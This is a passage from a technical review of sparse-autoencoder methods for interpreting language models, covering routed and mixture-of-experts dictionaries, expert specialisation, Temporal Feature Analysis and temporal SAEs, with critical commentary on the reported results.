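Mudide and colleagues trained Switch SAEs mainly on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens of web text. The Switch SAEs often matched the reconstruction error of a TopK SAE with around a tenth of the compute, but were slightly worse with the same number of atoms. At layer 8, a Switch SAE with eight experts explained 98.7% of the variance, compared with 98.9% for TopK. The gap was larger for the output of that layer's MLP, 73.3% against 78.2%.

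### Why experts learn the same feature twice

Duplicated features probably cause the gap. Mudide and colleagues point out that features cannot be divided into groups that never occur together, so a feature that occurs in many contexts needs a copy in each expert that handles one of those contexts.

For example, suppose one expert holds the prose atoms d₁ and d₂ of the four-atom dictionary, and another holds the code atoms d₃ and d₄. A comment inside a program might produce the activation 3d₁ + 5d₄, with squared length 9 + 25 = 34. An undivided TopK autoencoder with k = 2 reconstructs it exactly. A Switch SAE can use only one expert, and the better choice, the code expert, recovers only 25 of the 34 (ignoring the factor p_i). If such comments are common, training will give the code expert its own copy of d₁.

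In a Switch SAE, 5 to 10% of atoms had a near-duplicate (another atom with a cosine similarity above 0.9), while a TopK SAE of the same size had practically none.

Duplicates make it harder to tell what changed between two datasets. If new text goes to a different expert, every nonzero entry of the code moves to a new position, even where the model represents the same things along the same directions. Someone who compared only which atoms were active would wrongly conclude that the features had changed. It is safer to match atoms across experts by direction before comparing codes.

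Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, blame the duplication on opening a single expert at a time. Their Scale SAE opens a set T of two or more, and one TopK chooses among all of their atoms together:

z = TopK(the entries of W_i x for every i in T)

x̂ = Σ p_i(x) D_i z_i, summed over i in T

Here z_i is the part of z that belongs to expert i. The experts share one TopK, so one might supply 30 of the 32 active atoms and another only two. In the example above, both experts could be active and together supply d₁ and d₄, so the code expert would not need its own copy of d₁.

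The measurements support this explanation. Models that activated one expert had many near-duplicate atoms, and models that activated two or more had far fewer. On 1,500 past-tense verbs, models that could activate several experts mainly used the same few, while the single-expert model spread the verbs evenly across its experts.

Xu and colleagues also add a learned number ω that pushes an expert's encoder vectors away from their average W̄_i:

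Ŵ_i = W̄_i + (1 + ω)(W_i − W̄_i)

Training always made ω positive. At 16 active atoms, the change cut the share of near-duplicates by more than half. Since W_i can take any value, the formula doesn't let the encoder express anything new, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds.

Xu and colleagues' headline results are 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than earlier mixture SAEs. In their main comparison, also on layer 8 of GPT-2, the Scale SAE's error was 37%, 42% and 43% below the next-best method's at 32, 64 and 128 active atoms. These numbers exaggerate the benefit of routing because they matched the methods by compute, which left the ordinary TopK SAE with only 768 atoms, against 24,576 for the Scale SAE. The Switch SAE also had 24,576 atoms but did not beat TopK, the opposite of what Mudide and colleagues found at equal compute. Its experts had 768 atoms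 each here, instead of 24,576, and single-expert training was unstable in a related experiment, so a weak baseline could explain some of the improvement.

Activating more experts does not make each one coherent either. For the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, one expert supplied atoms for plural nouns, plants, countable nouns and fruits, while another supplied two atoms for Apple the company.

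### Borrowing the model's own router

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, skip the extra router. They work with Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open mixture-of-experts model. In each of its mixture layers, a router picks 8 of 128 experts for every token, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights g_i:

y = Σ g_i y_i, where y_i is the output of expert i

(A further expert runs on every token, and Bistras and Johnson leave it out.) Their method, NR-SAE, gives each of the 128 experts its own bank of 512 atoms. When the frozen router runs expert 76, bank 76 opens. Each open bank selects up to four atoms:

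ŷ_i = D_i TopK₄(ReLU(W_i u + c_i))

The dictionary has 65,536 atoms. For each token, 8 × 512 = 4,096 of them are candidates and at most 8 × 4 = 32 are active. For reconstruction, the input u is the expert's own output y_i, as in an SAE. For prediction, u is the input x that all the experts share, as in a transcoder.

Bistras and Johnson trained both versions at block 15 of 30, on ten million tokens of C4, a collection of web text. They score each dictionary by explained variance:

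1 − Σ g_i²‖y_i − ŷ_i‖² / Σ g_i²‖y_i − ȳ‖²

where ȳ is the average expert output and the sums run over tokens and selected experts. A score of 0 is no better than always answering ȳ, and a score of 1 is perfect.

A higher score could come from storing more atoms, from having fewer candidates to choose among, or from dividing the data in any way. Three control dictionaries, each selecting 32 atoms per token, separate these possibilities.

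| Dictionary | What chooses the bank | Banks × atoms | Candidates per token | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | The expert | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide rank banks | The expert's rank, 1 to 8 | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Narrow rank banks | The expert's rank, 1 to 8 | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled experts | The expert, reshuffled for every text sequence | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

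The wide control has as many atoms and parameters as NR-SAE but assigns outputs to banks by the router's ranking instead of by expert, so the top choice's output goes to bank 1, the second choice's to bank 2, and so on. NR-SAE's lead over it therefore can't come from size. The narrow control has the same number of candidates per token as NR-SAE, so a shorter list to search doesn't explain the result either, although this control stores only a sixteenth as many atoms. The shuffled control has the same architecture as NR-SAE but no stable link between expert and bank, so its banks have to fit the outputs of every expert.

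NR-SAE won every comparison, and its worst training run beat the best run of every control. Its lead over the wide control in reconstruction is small, at 0.038 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.040). Its lead over the shuffled control in prediction is very large but less impressive than it looks, because all eight open banks receive the same x, and a bank in the shuffled version has no information about which expert to imitate.

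The table's scores after ten million tokens partly reflect how quickly each dictionary trains. The wide control could match the narrow one by leaving 7,680 atoms in each bank unused, so with enough training it should do at least about as well, but it did worse in prediction, at 0.347 compared with 0.371. Bistras and Johnson describe their comparison as one of early efficiency. NR-SAE also took 10 to 16% longer to train than the wide control.

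Part of the gain may come free with the architecture. The last step in each expert multiplies a list h of 704 numbers by a fixed matrix V_i:

y_i = V_i h = h₁v₁ + … + h₇₀₄v₇₀₄

where the v's are the columns of V_i. Every output is a combination of these 704 vectors, so it lies in a subspace of at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions. The identity of the expert gives away this subspace before any training. If two experts' subspaces were unrelated, an atom that fits one would have on average only a quarter of its squared length in the other, so a shared bank would waste much of its capacity.

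Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the lead this explains. They suggest a simple baseline that keeps the four largest terms h_j v_j for each expert and needs no dictionary. If it did nearly as well, the trained banks would add little. It would also be useful to train a new router over the same 128 banks, to see whether the model's router chooses banks better or only saves compute.

They also did not test whether people can interpret the atoms, whether changing an atom has the expected effect on the model, or how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real output. The results cover one layer of one model, and both the training and evaluation text came from C4, so they are not direct evidence about performance on shifted data. The evaluation set had guided some earlier design choices, and the NR-SAE runs were complete before the controls were planned.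 Both of these could favour NR-SAE.

### Does an expert correspond to a context?

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that each expert specialises in a collection of narrow, mostly unrelated features. One expert, for example, ran on both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without much interference. If each expert instead handled one kind of text, the list of open banks would be a readable description of the context.

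To find the features behind an expert's selection, Lasy and colleagues take residual-stream SAEs and define the margin m_i(x) as the router's score for expert i minus the score it has to beat. The effect of feature f on the margin is approximately

z_f d_fᵀ∇m_i(x)

where z_f is the feature's coefficient and d_f its atom. They prefer features whose positive effect is larger when the expert runs than when it doesn't. They then sort descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning and count how many clusters an expert's top 20 features cover. The average was 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Random assignment would give about 16.6.

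Lasy and colleagues contrast these averages with 1, the value they expect if an expert has a single domain. That standard seems too strict, since a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. The comparison with random assignment is more informative. On that scale, experts are about a third of the way from a random collection to a single cluster, so their themes are loose.

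Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and most of their one-sentence descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The descriptions by Lasy and colleagues scored only 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. But the two tests used different shares of positive examples. Always answering "active" would score 0.67 in the test by Herbst and colleagues, where half of the examples were positive, and 0.26 in the test by Lasy and colleagues, where 15% were. When Lasy and colleagues ran the method of Herbst and colleagues in their own test, it scored 0.38 and 0.31.

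The two views are easier to reconcile than they appear from the scores, because Herbst and colleagues wrote their descriptions from the passages where an expert's output was largest. An expert may do one recognisable thing in those passages and still run on many other tokens.

Context does influence routing. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compares pairs of sentences that share a word, and the two occurrences shared fewer experts when the word had different senses. But an open bank in NR-SAE mainly shows which weights ran, and finding out what the text was about still requires looking at the active atoms. Gemma 4 may be somewhat easier to read than the models Lasy and colleagues studied, because it runs only one in sixteen of its experts on each token. Herbst and colleagues found clearer specialisation in models that run a smaller share of their experts.

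### If new inputs take a different route

One experiment is relevant to distribution shift. Xu and colleagues trained their dictionaries on web text and also tested them on biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The Scale SAE had the lowest reconstruction error in nearly all settings, while the Switch SAE fell further behind than it had on web text, especially with 32 or more active atoms. They didn't report which experts the router selected, so it's unclear whether routing caused the larger gap. The rest of this analysis is inference from the equations.

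A Switch SAE can fail on new text even when its dictionary contains every atom it needs. Text such as a comment in a program may combine features that rarely occurred together in training, and the atoms for those features may sit in different experts. Activating several experts reduces this risk, but the router may still leave out one that holds a needed atom.

Both designs also multiply their output by the router's probability. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs flatten the router's probabilities in a related system, which adds small trainable experts to a language model. Suppose the same happens in a Switch SAE, and the probability drops from the typical 0.9, to which the coefficients have adapted, to 0.5. Even if the expert, the atoms and their relative strengths are all correct, the reconstruction, measured from b, has only 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the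 right length, and the squared error is about 20% of the correct squared length. Rescaling the output would fix this without new atoms.

NR-SAE avoids both problems. Even if the model chose a poor expert, NR-SAE uses the bank for the expert that ran and doesn't scale its reconstruction of that expert by the router's weight. Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing by Analogy* that frozen routers are brittle under distribution shift, and they improved results by reusing expert choices that had worked on similar past inputs. But an account of what the model computed should use the bank for the expert the model chose.

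NR-SAE's weak point is its training data. Each bank learns only from tokens that reach its expert. Ten million tokens give each bank 625,000 outputs on average, but far fewer if its expert is seldom used on web text. The loss also gives little weight to outputs with a small g_i. New text could send many tokens to an expert that was rarely used in training, or give a large weight to one whose weight was small, and in both cases the bank would be poorly trained. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that recovering an expert's function over its whole domain takes enough exposure across that domain.

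The results from Lasy and colleagues suggest that big changes in which experts run may be uncommon. They split about ten million tokens from The Pile into 16 sources, such as GitHub and ArXiv, and compared each source's share of an expert's tokens with its share of all tokens. By Bayes' rule, this ratio also compares how often the expert runs on that source with how often it runs overall:

p(source | expert) / p(source) = p(expert | source) / p(expert)

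In gpt-oss-20b most of the ratios were close to 1, although a few experts had ratios far from 1. If Gemma 4 is similar, most banks would open about as often on program code as on web pages, and most of the change between the two would happen inside the banks.

Because the matrix V_i is fixed, new inputs cannot push an expert's outputs out of their subspace of at most 704 dimensions. They can still move the outputs to a different part of that subspace, and a bank's 512 atoms cannot span all 704 dimensions. For prediction, the bank's encoder must also approximate a nonlinear function on inputs unlike its training data. Measuring how often each bank opens on program code, and the explained variance within each bank, would distinguish changes in routing from changes within the experts.

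## Temporal Feature Analysis, which separates what earlier text predicts from what is new

Mixtures of regions and routed autoencoders choose a decomposition from one token's activation, or from the experts that ran on it, so earlier text affects the choice only indirectly. Temporal Feature Analysis, by Lubana and colleagues, uses the earlier activations directly to split each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new. The conference version of their paper calls the method a Temporal SAE, but Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) use that name for a different method in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*.

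The case for Temporal Feature Analysis is that the statistics of activations change along a text, while standard SAEs assume that they don't. There is good evidence for the first claim, but the second is weaker than it looks.

### How activations change along a text

To count the directions in use at position t, Lubana and colleagues take activations at that position from many texts, scale each to length 1 and compute

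d(t) = 1 / E[(x·x′)²]

where x and x′ come from different texts. If each activation pointed along one of k perpendicular directions, chosen at random, two of them would coincide with probability 1/k and otherwise have a dot product of 0, so d would equal k.

This number, which the paper calls the intrinsic dimension, rises steadily with position in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It stays nearly constant in a stationary surrogate made by shuffling the positions within each text. Later activations therefore spread over more directions than earlier ones, presumably because they carry information about more text.

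The trend in d is more trustworthy than its absolute value. For Gemma on web text, d is about 90 to 120 in one plot by Lubana and colleagues and about 6 to 10 in another, probably because they subtracted the average activation in only one case. If the average activation accounts for a third of the squared length, E[(x·x′)²] is at least (1/3)², so d can't exceed 9 however many directions the rest spans.

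A growing d is also consistent with a fixed dictionary. The derivation of the measure assumes that activations have the form x_t = D a_t, where the distribution of the coefficients a_t changes with position but the dictionary D does not. Under this model, the active features and their strengths change through a text, while their directions stay the same.

Correlations between tokens also change with position. The cosine similarity between an activation and the one ten tokens earlier depends on where the pair is in the text. The surrogate here replaces the similarities at each distance with their average over all positions. It is therefore independent of position by definition and only illustrates what stationarity would look like.

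Lubana and colleagues subtract the average and project each activation onto the span of the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, the projection keeps up to 80% of the variance. Five hundred random directions would keep 22% in Gemma, which has 2,304 dimensions, and 12% in Llama.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, though. Activations concentrate in certain directions whatever the text, so 500 activations from unrelated documents would probably also keep far more than 22%, and only the improvement over that figure would be due to context. The projection also uses the current activation to choose the coefficients, so it shows that earlier activations span most of the right directions, which is a weaker result than showing that they can predict the current one.

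### What a sparsity penalty assumes about time

The training loss of an SAE is a sum over tokens. Lubana and colleagues read this sum as Bayesian inference, following Olshausen and Field. Minimising squared error plus a penalty gives the most probable codes if the errors are Gaussian and the prior distribution of the codes is

p(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σ_t ‖z_t‖₁) = Π_t exp(−λ‖z_t‖₁)

The exponential of a sum is a product, so this prior treats the codes at different positions as independent draws from a single distribution. Penalties on the number of active atoms also add up over tokens, as does TopK's rule when written as a penalty on any departure from k. Lubana and colleagues conclude that SAEs assume that concepts are uncorrelated over time and that the number of active concepts stays roughly constant, and therefore fail to capture local correlations in activations.

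The derivation is right, but the last conclusion doesn't follow from it. A prior describes what we expect before seeing any data. Once the activations are known, the best z_t depends on x_t, and similar activations generally get similar codes. With perpendicular atoms, for example, the penalty just lowers each coefficient by λ/2. If a feature's true strength drifts from 5 to 3 over a paragraph, its coefficient drifts too, so the coefficients of neighbouring tokens stay correlated.

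Measurements on ordinary SAEs support the same conclusion. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the component of the activation along an atom for up to 512 tokens after that atom fires, in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. On natural text, the component stays clearly above its average even at the longest distance. A power-law fit to the decay gives an exponent of −0.32, compared with about −0.9 on shuffled text. After 64 tokens, the fitted curve has fallen to about 26% of its one-token value on natural text and about 2% on shuffled text. Fixed atoms can therefore pick up information that lasts for hundreds of tokens, although the paper measures the activation's component along the atom, not the sparse coefficient.

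The claim about a constant number of concepts has a similar problem, since only TopK forces the same number of atoms on every token. Independent draws from one distribution can still vary, as rolls of a die do. A ReLU autoencoder can activate 20 atoms on one token and 200 on the next, as long as the extra atoms reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so late tokens can use more atoms than early ones. Its exact rule isn't independent over time, since each atom used on one token leaves one fewer for the others.

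An independent prior doesn't pool evidence across tokens. When two atoms fit an activation about equally well, an SAE's prior doesn't favor the one used on the previous token, and its encoder couldn't do so anyway because it receives only the current activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* adds to each coefficient a learned multiple of the same atom's coefficient one token earlier. This removes 0.6 to 0.9% of the reconstruction error in Pythia and about 0.4% in Gemma. Each atom can use only its own past in this correction, so a method that combines many atoms over many tokens might reduce the error further.

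### Why nearby activations can get unrelated codes

Lubana and colleagues' second theoretical argument is geometric. Suppose activations near a point x lie on a smooth m-dimensional surface, and an SAE reconstructs them well with k active atoms, where k is less than m. Then the set of active atoms, or support, must differ between some points near x, a change they call support switching. If the same k atoms were active throughout, all the reconstructions would lie in a flat region of at most k dimensions, which can't match an m-dimensional patch of the surface.

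For example, suppose activations vary in both direction and length within a plane, so m = 2, and an SAE represents each activation with one atom from a list spaced 10 degrees apart. Activations at 14 and 16 degrees are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. The first gets the atom at 10 degrees and the second the atom at 20, so their codes have a similarity of 0, and comparing the codes would suggest a complete change of features. The reconstruction is still good, because each atom is only 4 degrees off and misses sin² 4°, or 0.5%, of the squared length.

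The main text states the proposition for k ≤ m, but the proof covers only k < m, and the case k = m can fail. For example, the prose activations in the four-atom example fill a two-dimensional region, and the same two atoms reconstruct all of them exactly. The proposition also depends on how accurate a reconstruction must be to count as "well". Switches occur arbitrarily close to x if reconstruction must be exact, but if some error is allowed, one set of atoms can serve a whole neighbourhood whose variation is smaller than that error, and the switch may happen only further away.

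A bigger problem is that d(t) doesn't measure the dimension the proposition depends on. The proposition needs the local dimension m to exceed k, whereas d(t) measures how widely activations from different texts spread overall. A long curve that winds through a hundred directions has a large d but a local dimension of 1. So the growth of d along a text doesn't show that SAEs run out of active atoms. Switching of this kind may well be common, and could explain why one concept often splits across several atoms, but showing that would require estimating the local dimension at each position. The conference version of the paper omits the proposition.

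### Splitting each activation in two

Temporal Feature Analysis writes each activation as a predictable part plus a novel part, both built from one dictionary D. It first passes every activation through the dictionary and a small encoder φ, a linear map with a ReLU:

u_i = φ(Dᵀx_i)

An attention layer then averages the earlier tokens' vectors. In slightly simplified notation, with learned matrices A, B and V,

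a_i = softmax of (A u_t)·(B u_i) over all earlier tokens i < t

z_p = Σ a_i V u_i  (predictable code)

The weights a_i are positive and add up to 1, and are largest for the earlier tokens that best match the current one. An ordinary sparse encoder describes what remains:

z_n = TopK(Dᵀ(x_t − D z_p))  (novel code)

x̂_t = D(z_p + z_n)

BatchTopK can take the place of TopK. Training minimises the squared error of x̂_t, and the sparsity rule applies only to z_n.

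This example uses the four-atom dictionary again and assumes that the encoder and V pass the coefficients through unchanged and that attention weights earlier tokens equally. If the earlier activations are 4d₁ and 4d₁ + 2d₂, the predictable code is the average of their coefficients, (4, 1, 0, 0). If the current activation is 4d₁ + d₂ + 5d₄, the remainder is 5d₄, and a novel code with one active atom, (0, 0, 0, 5), completes the reconstruction exactly. If the same activation instead follows two tokens that both have the activation 5d₄, the predictable code is (0, 0, 0, 5), and a novel code with one active atom, (4, 0, 0, 0), leaves an error of d₂.

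The same activation therefore gets different codes after different texts, whereas an ordinary SAE always gives it the same code. In the notation x ≈ b_s + D_s z, the offset b_s = D z_p depends on the context s, while the dictionary D_s is the same D in every context. This handles contexts where familiar features form a steady background. If a new kind of text moved a concept to a different direction, the method would need a new dictionary, as an SAE would.

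The "predictable" component z_p describes the current activation in terms of earlier ones, but the current activation sets the attention weights that determine which earlier ones are used. This means z_p is not a forecast made before the token arrives.

Both codes can use any atom, but training mostly divides the atoms between them. In Gemma, about 2,000 atoms mainly serve the predictable code and about 8,000 the novel code. A version with two separate dictionaries trained slightly better. Because the atoms are divided, a concept might have one atom when it first appears and another once it is background, and someone tracking it through a text would have to follow both.

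### What each part reconstructs

Lubana and colleagues trained their method and three kinds of SAE on a billion activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, run on The Pile. The normalised squared errors on three kinds of text were:

| Method | Stories | Web text | Program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.152 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.149 |
| TopK SAE | 0.155 | 0.144 | 0.154 |
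| ReLU SAE | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Predictable code alone | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The last row is a separate model trained with only the attention part. Temporal Feature Analysis has the same error as the best SAE on web text, a lower error on stories and a slightly higher one on code. These comparisons match the sparsity of its novel code, but nothing limits the number of atoms in its predictable code. An SAE allowed as many active atoms in total would also have a lower error, so the comparison somewhat favors Temporal Feature Analysis.

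In the full method, the predictable part accounts for 74 to 81% of the reconstruction's length. It explains 11 to 17% of the variance after subtracting the average, and the novel part explains 64 to 66%. The 11 to 17% is the figure comparable to the 80% of variance that a 500-token context explained, because both were measured after subtracting the average. Lubana and colleagues instead say that the 74 to 81% agrees with that 80%.

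The predictable part is long but hardly varies, so it must consist largely of something that most tokens share. Much of it may be the average activation, which an SAE can store in its constant offset b. The changing contextual signal would then be well below 80%.

The reported errors on web text are hard to reconcile with the other figures. When each part is used alone, the normalised error is 0.49 for the predictable part and 4.28 for the novel part. Because the two parts are almost perpendicular, these errors should add up to about 1. Different scaling, or a few extreme tokens, might explain the discrepancy.

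### Slow signals, stories and grammar

The best evidence for the split comes from how the codes change over time. Lubana and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the activations along a story and separated slow changes (more than about 20 tokens per cycle) from fast ones. Each part held roughly half of the signal. They compared both parts with each code using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between tokens in one set of vectors match those in another.

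| Source of the code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Temporal Feature Analysis cleanly separates what earlier text predicts from what is new, while SAE codes mix the two. Some of this separation is automatic, because averaging over earlier tokens smooths any signal. A comparison with a plain running average of the activations or of an SAE's codes is missing. If that average also scored around 0.75 on the slow half, the learned attention would add little.

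Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event, such as two girls counting stars and then typing a Python program, and label the events. In the conference version of the paper, the predictable code had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 between tokens of the same event and −0.04 between tokens of different events. For TopK, the averages were 0.13 and 0.02. But tokens in the same event are also closer together, so any slowly changing code would show a gap. Comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances, with and without a boundary between them, would separate the effect of events from that of distance.

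Adding random noise to the input activations also affected Temporal Feature Analysis less than the SAEs. At a noise level where the SAEs' explained variance fell to about zero, Temporal Feature Analysis still explained some of the variance. This is expected, because averaging over n earlier tokens reduces independent noise by a factor of up to √n. Averaging wouldn't remove the shift caused by a new kind of text, however, because that shift moves all the activations together.

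Garden path sentences are a harder case. In "The old man the boat", readers first take "the old man" as a phrase, then reach "the boat" and have to reread "man" as the verb. Clustering the predictable codes groups "man" with "the boat", which Lubana and colleagues take as evidence of the correct parse. SAE codes group the words according to the misleading first reading.

However, a language model can only guess the correct parse at "man", because it reads from left to right and its activation there is exactly the same as in "The old man walked home". "The boat" can affect only the activations from that point on. The predictable codes for "the boat" are averages over earlier tokens, including "man", so some similarity between the two is built in.

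Lubana and colleagues also compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They argue that a good code should represent all valid readings of the verb until the object appears, so the similarity between subject and verb should be about the same in both versions. The similarity differed by 0.03 for the predictable code (0.47 and 0.44), 0.29 for TopK and 0.39 for BatchTopK. But a code that ignored grammar would also give the same similarity for both versions. Sensitivity to the change of subject could even be desirable, since the two sentences have different subjects.

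### A map learned from a random walk

Words mostly keep their usual meanings in the experiments on stories and grammar, but Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, designed a task where the relations between words exist only in the current text. They assign unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", to the points of a square grid, a ring or a hexagonal grid. They generate the text by moving randomly from neighbour to neighbour and listing the words visited. After enough steps, a language model reading this text mostly predicts neighbours of the current word, and plotting its activations along their two main directions of variation shows the words arranged in the shape of the grid or ring.

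This is a distribution shift within one text. The representation of "apple" moves towards those of its new neighbours, regardless of what those words usually mean. Lubana and colleagues ran the task on a 3-by-3 grid with walks of 500 tokens. The predictable code showed the grid clearly, while the SAE codes and the novel code showed it only in part.

They also tried to change the model's apparent position on the grid. They moved the last token's representation to the position of a target word and checked whether the model then predicted the target's neighbours. This worked for 4 of the 9 words with the predictable code and for essentially none with the SAEs. They report in the appendix that edits of the novel code also had an effect for 2 of those 4 words, although they write in the main text that no other representation allowed such edits.

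Four successes out of nine is a modest result. A word on a 3-by-3 grid has 2.7 neighbours on average, so if success only required the model's top prediction to be a neighbour of the target, picking words at random would succeed about 2.7 times out of 9. The failure of the SAE edits is some evidence that the result was not luck, but the experiment used one small graph in one model, and the conference version omits it.

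Researchers also dispute what the grid in the activations means. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points out that a model can do the task without any map. Induction circuits are groups of attention heads that predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Words that follow each other in the walk are always neighbours, so this copying always gives a valid step. Removing these heads substantially worsened the model's predictions.

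Averaging can produce even the grid shape, without the model having a map. If attention adds to each word's activation a little of the words that appeared next to it, neighbours become more alike. Differences between adjacent words shrink faster than differences between opposite corners, and the largest remaining directions of variation trace the grid. The attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis also averages over the walk, where recent words are near the current one, so the predictable code could show a sharper grid than the model itself uses. A running average of SAE codes would be the right control here too.

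Copying is probably not the whole explanation. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on two different graphs in one text. At intermediate mixtures, the activations contained both layouts at once, in perpendicular subspaces. Inserting late-layer activations from a text with a single graph almost fully transferred the preference for that graph. Adding the difference between the two graphs' activations also shifted predictions in the expected direction, while control vectors of the same length and others computed from shuffled labels did not. They conclude that models infer structure and copy recent transitions in parallel.

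Whether a model uses the map depends on what follows the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori and colleagues (2026) put the walk in the user's message and asked the model to give the next word in its reply. Models did much worse than when they could continue the walk directly, and longer walks didn't fix this. According to *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), a few worked examples can get models to use the map, for instance to find the word two steps to the right.

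A layout that is clearly visible in the activations may affect the output in one setting and hardly at all in another, so the edits, though weak, are more informative than the pictures.

### From a base model to a chat model

Lubana and colleagues came closest to a test under distribution shift when they applied the decompositions trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, without retraining, to activations from the version Google had trained further to follow instructions. The inputs were the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations from the public UltraChat collection. For each method, they used UMAP, an algorithm that reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbouring points together, and traced a conversation's path through the resulting map.

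They measured how much the path winds by its tortuosity, which is low for a straight path. The conference version by Lubana and colleagues gives these values:

| Representation | Tortuosity |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 24.8 |
| ReLU SAE | 32.2 |
| TopK SAE | 29.1 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 26.5 |
| Novel code | 30.0 |
| Predictable code | 2.0 |

The predictable code also separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and arranged tokens smoothly by position, which none of the other representations did cleanly.

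A smooth path is a weak sign that a decomposition still works, because a running average would be smooth on any input, including one that the dictionary described badly. The raw activations wind almost as much as the SAE codes do, so the SAEs follow the activations they are meant to describe, while the predictable code is smoother than the activations. This smoothness carried over to the chat model. On a short story from the kind of text used for the other tests, the predictable code scored 2.8 and the raw activations 76.9, where lower is smoother.

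The code may separate the speakers only because it tracks position in the text. Most of these conversations have a single turn within the first 350 tokens, so the user's words come first and the assistant's come afterwards. Position alone would therefore separate the speakers in many of them. Testing longer conversations with many turns would show whether the code returns to the same area each time the user speaks.

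The test also doesn't show that the atoms kept their meanings, or that editing them has the same effect in the chat model as in the base model. For example, a direction for factuality could reverse its meaning halfway through a dialogue without bending the path. Comparing the two models' reconstruction error on the chats would be a simple first check. It would also help to run the base model on the same chats, because the experiment changes both the model and the kind of text.

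### Density, training and depth

The predictable code is dense, with many atoms active at once, so researchers can't read it atom by atom as they do an SAE. Lubana and colleagues point out that it is simple in another way, because its effective rank (roughly, the number of independent directions it uses within a text) is only about 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the novel code. Someone could try to name those directions, but so far the evidence about them is mainly similarity maps and plots. The readable atoms are in the novel code, and the published examples, for themes such as optimism and slang, look much like ordinary SAE features.

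The method also still assumes independence, but only for the novel code. Lubana and colleagues accept that the part earlier text doesn't predict may well be correlated over time. For instance, if a text introduces a new subject, several tokens in a row may carry related new information.

Training can fail because the two codes compete to explain the same activation. The novel code does most of the reconstruction at first, since reconstructing an activation is easier than predicting it. In a successful run, the predictable code later does most of it, but in some runs the novel code suddenly becomes dominant again and the predictable code becomes useless. This failure was rare in Gemma, and frequent in Llama until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK. They suggest preventing the competition by training the predictable code to reconstruct the activation by itself and the novel code to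 reconstruct only the remainder.

At layer 26 of Llama, about four fifths of the way through the model, the predictable part never came to dominate. Lubana and colleagues think that late layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next word, and that ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better. This is plausible, but training fails in the same way in middle layers, so the optimisation could also be the cause. The paper's other Llama results come from unfinished runs and are meant only to give an impression of whether the trends carry over.

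Independent tests of the method are scarce. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* compares it with other methods on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini described each feature, then used that description to predict where the feature would be active in new passages. The comparison scores only the method's novel code, so it doesn't test whether the predictable code is interpretable.

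## Temporal and persistent sparse autoencoders

Temporal Feature Analysis puts the part of an activation that earlier text predicts into a dense code, whose individual atoms are hard to interpret. Two other methods keep the code sparse and let individual features stay active for several tokens. Temporal SAEs encourage this persistence with an extra term in the training loss, while Persistent SAEs give each feature a memory that decays at its own rate.

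### High-level and low-level features

Bhalla and colleagues use a simple model of language production in which each word depends on high-level variables h_t, such as the subject and the speaker's intent, and low-level variables l_t, such as the word's grammatical gender. They assume that the activation x_t encodes both, so x_t = g(h_t, l_t) for some invertible function g. They also assume that h_t stays nearly constant within a text and is enough on its own to reconstruct x_t roughly, with l_t supplying the details.

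A Temporal SAE reserves the first 20% of its atoms, D_H, for high-level features, with coefficients z_H. These atoms have to reconstruct the activation both by themselves and together with all the others:

‖x_t − b − D_H z_H‖² + ‖x_t − b − D z‖²

This nested loss comes from an earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE, which makes that the natural baseline. The new part is a contrastive term. Training takes N pairs of neighbouring tokens, mostly from different texts. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the later token in pair i and that of the earlier token in pair j. The term is

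−(1/N) Σ_i log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

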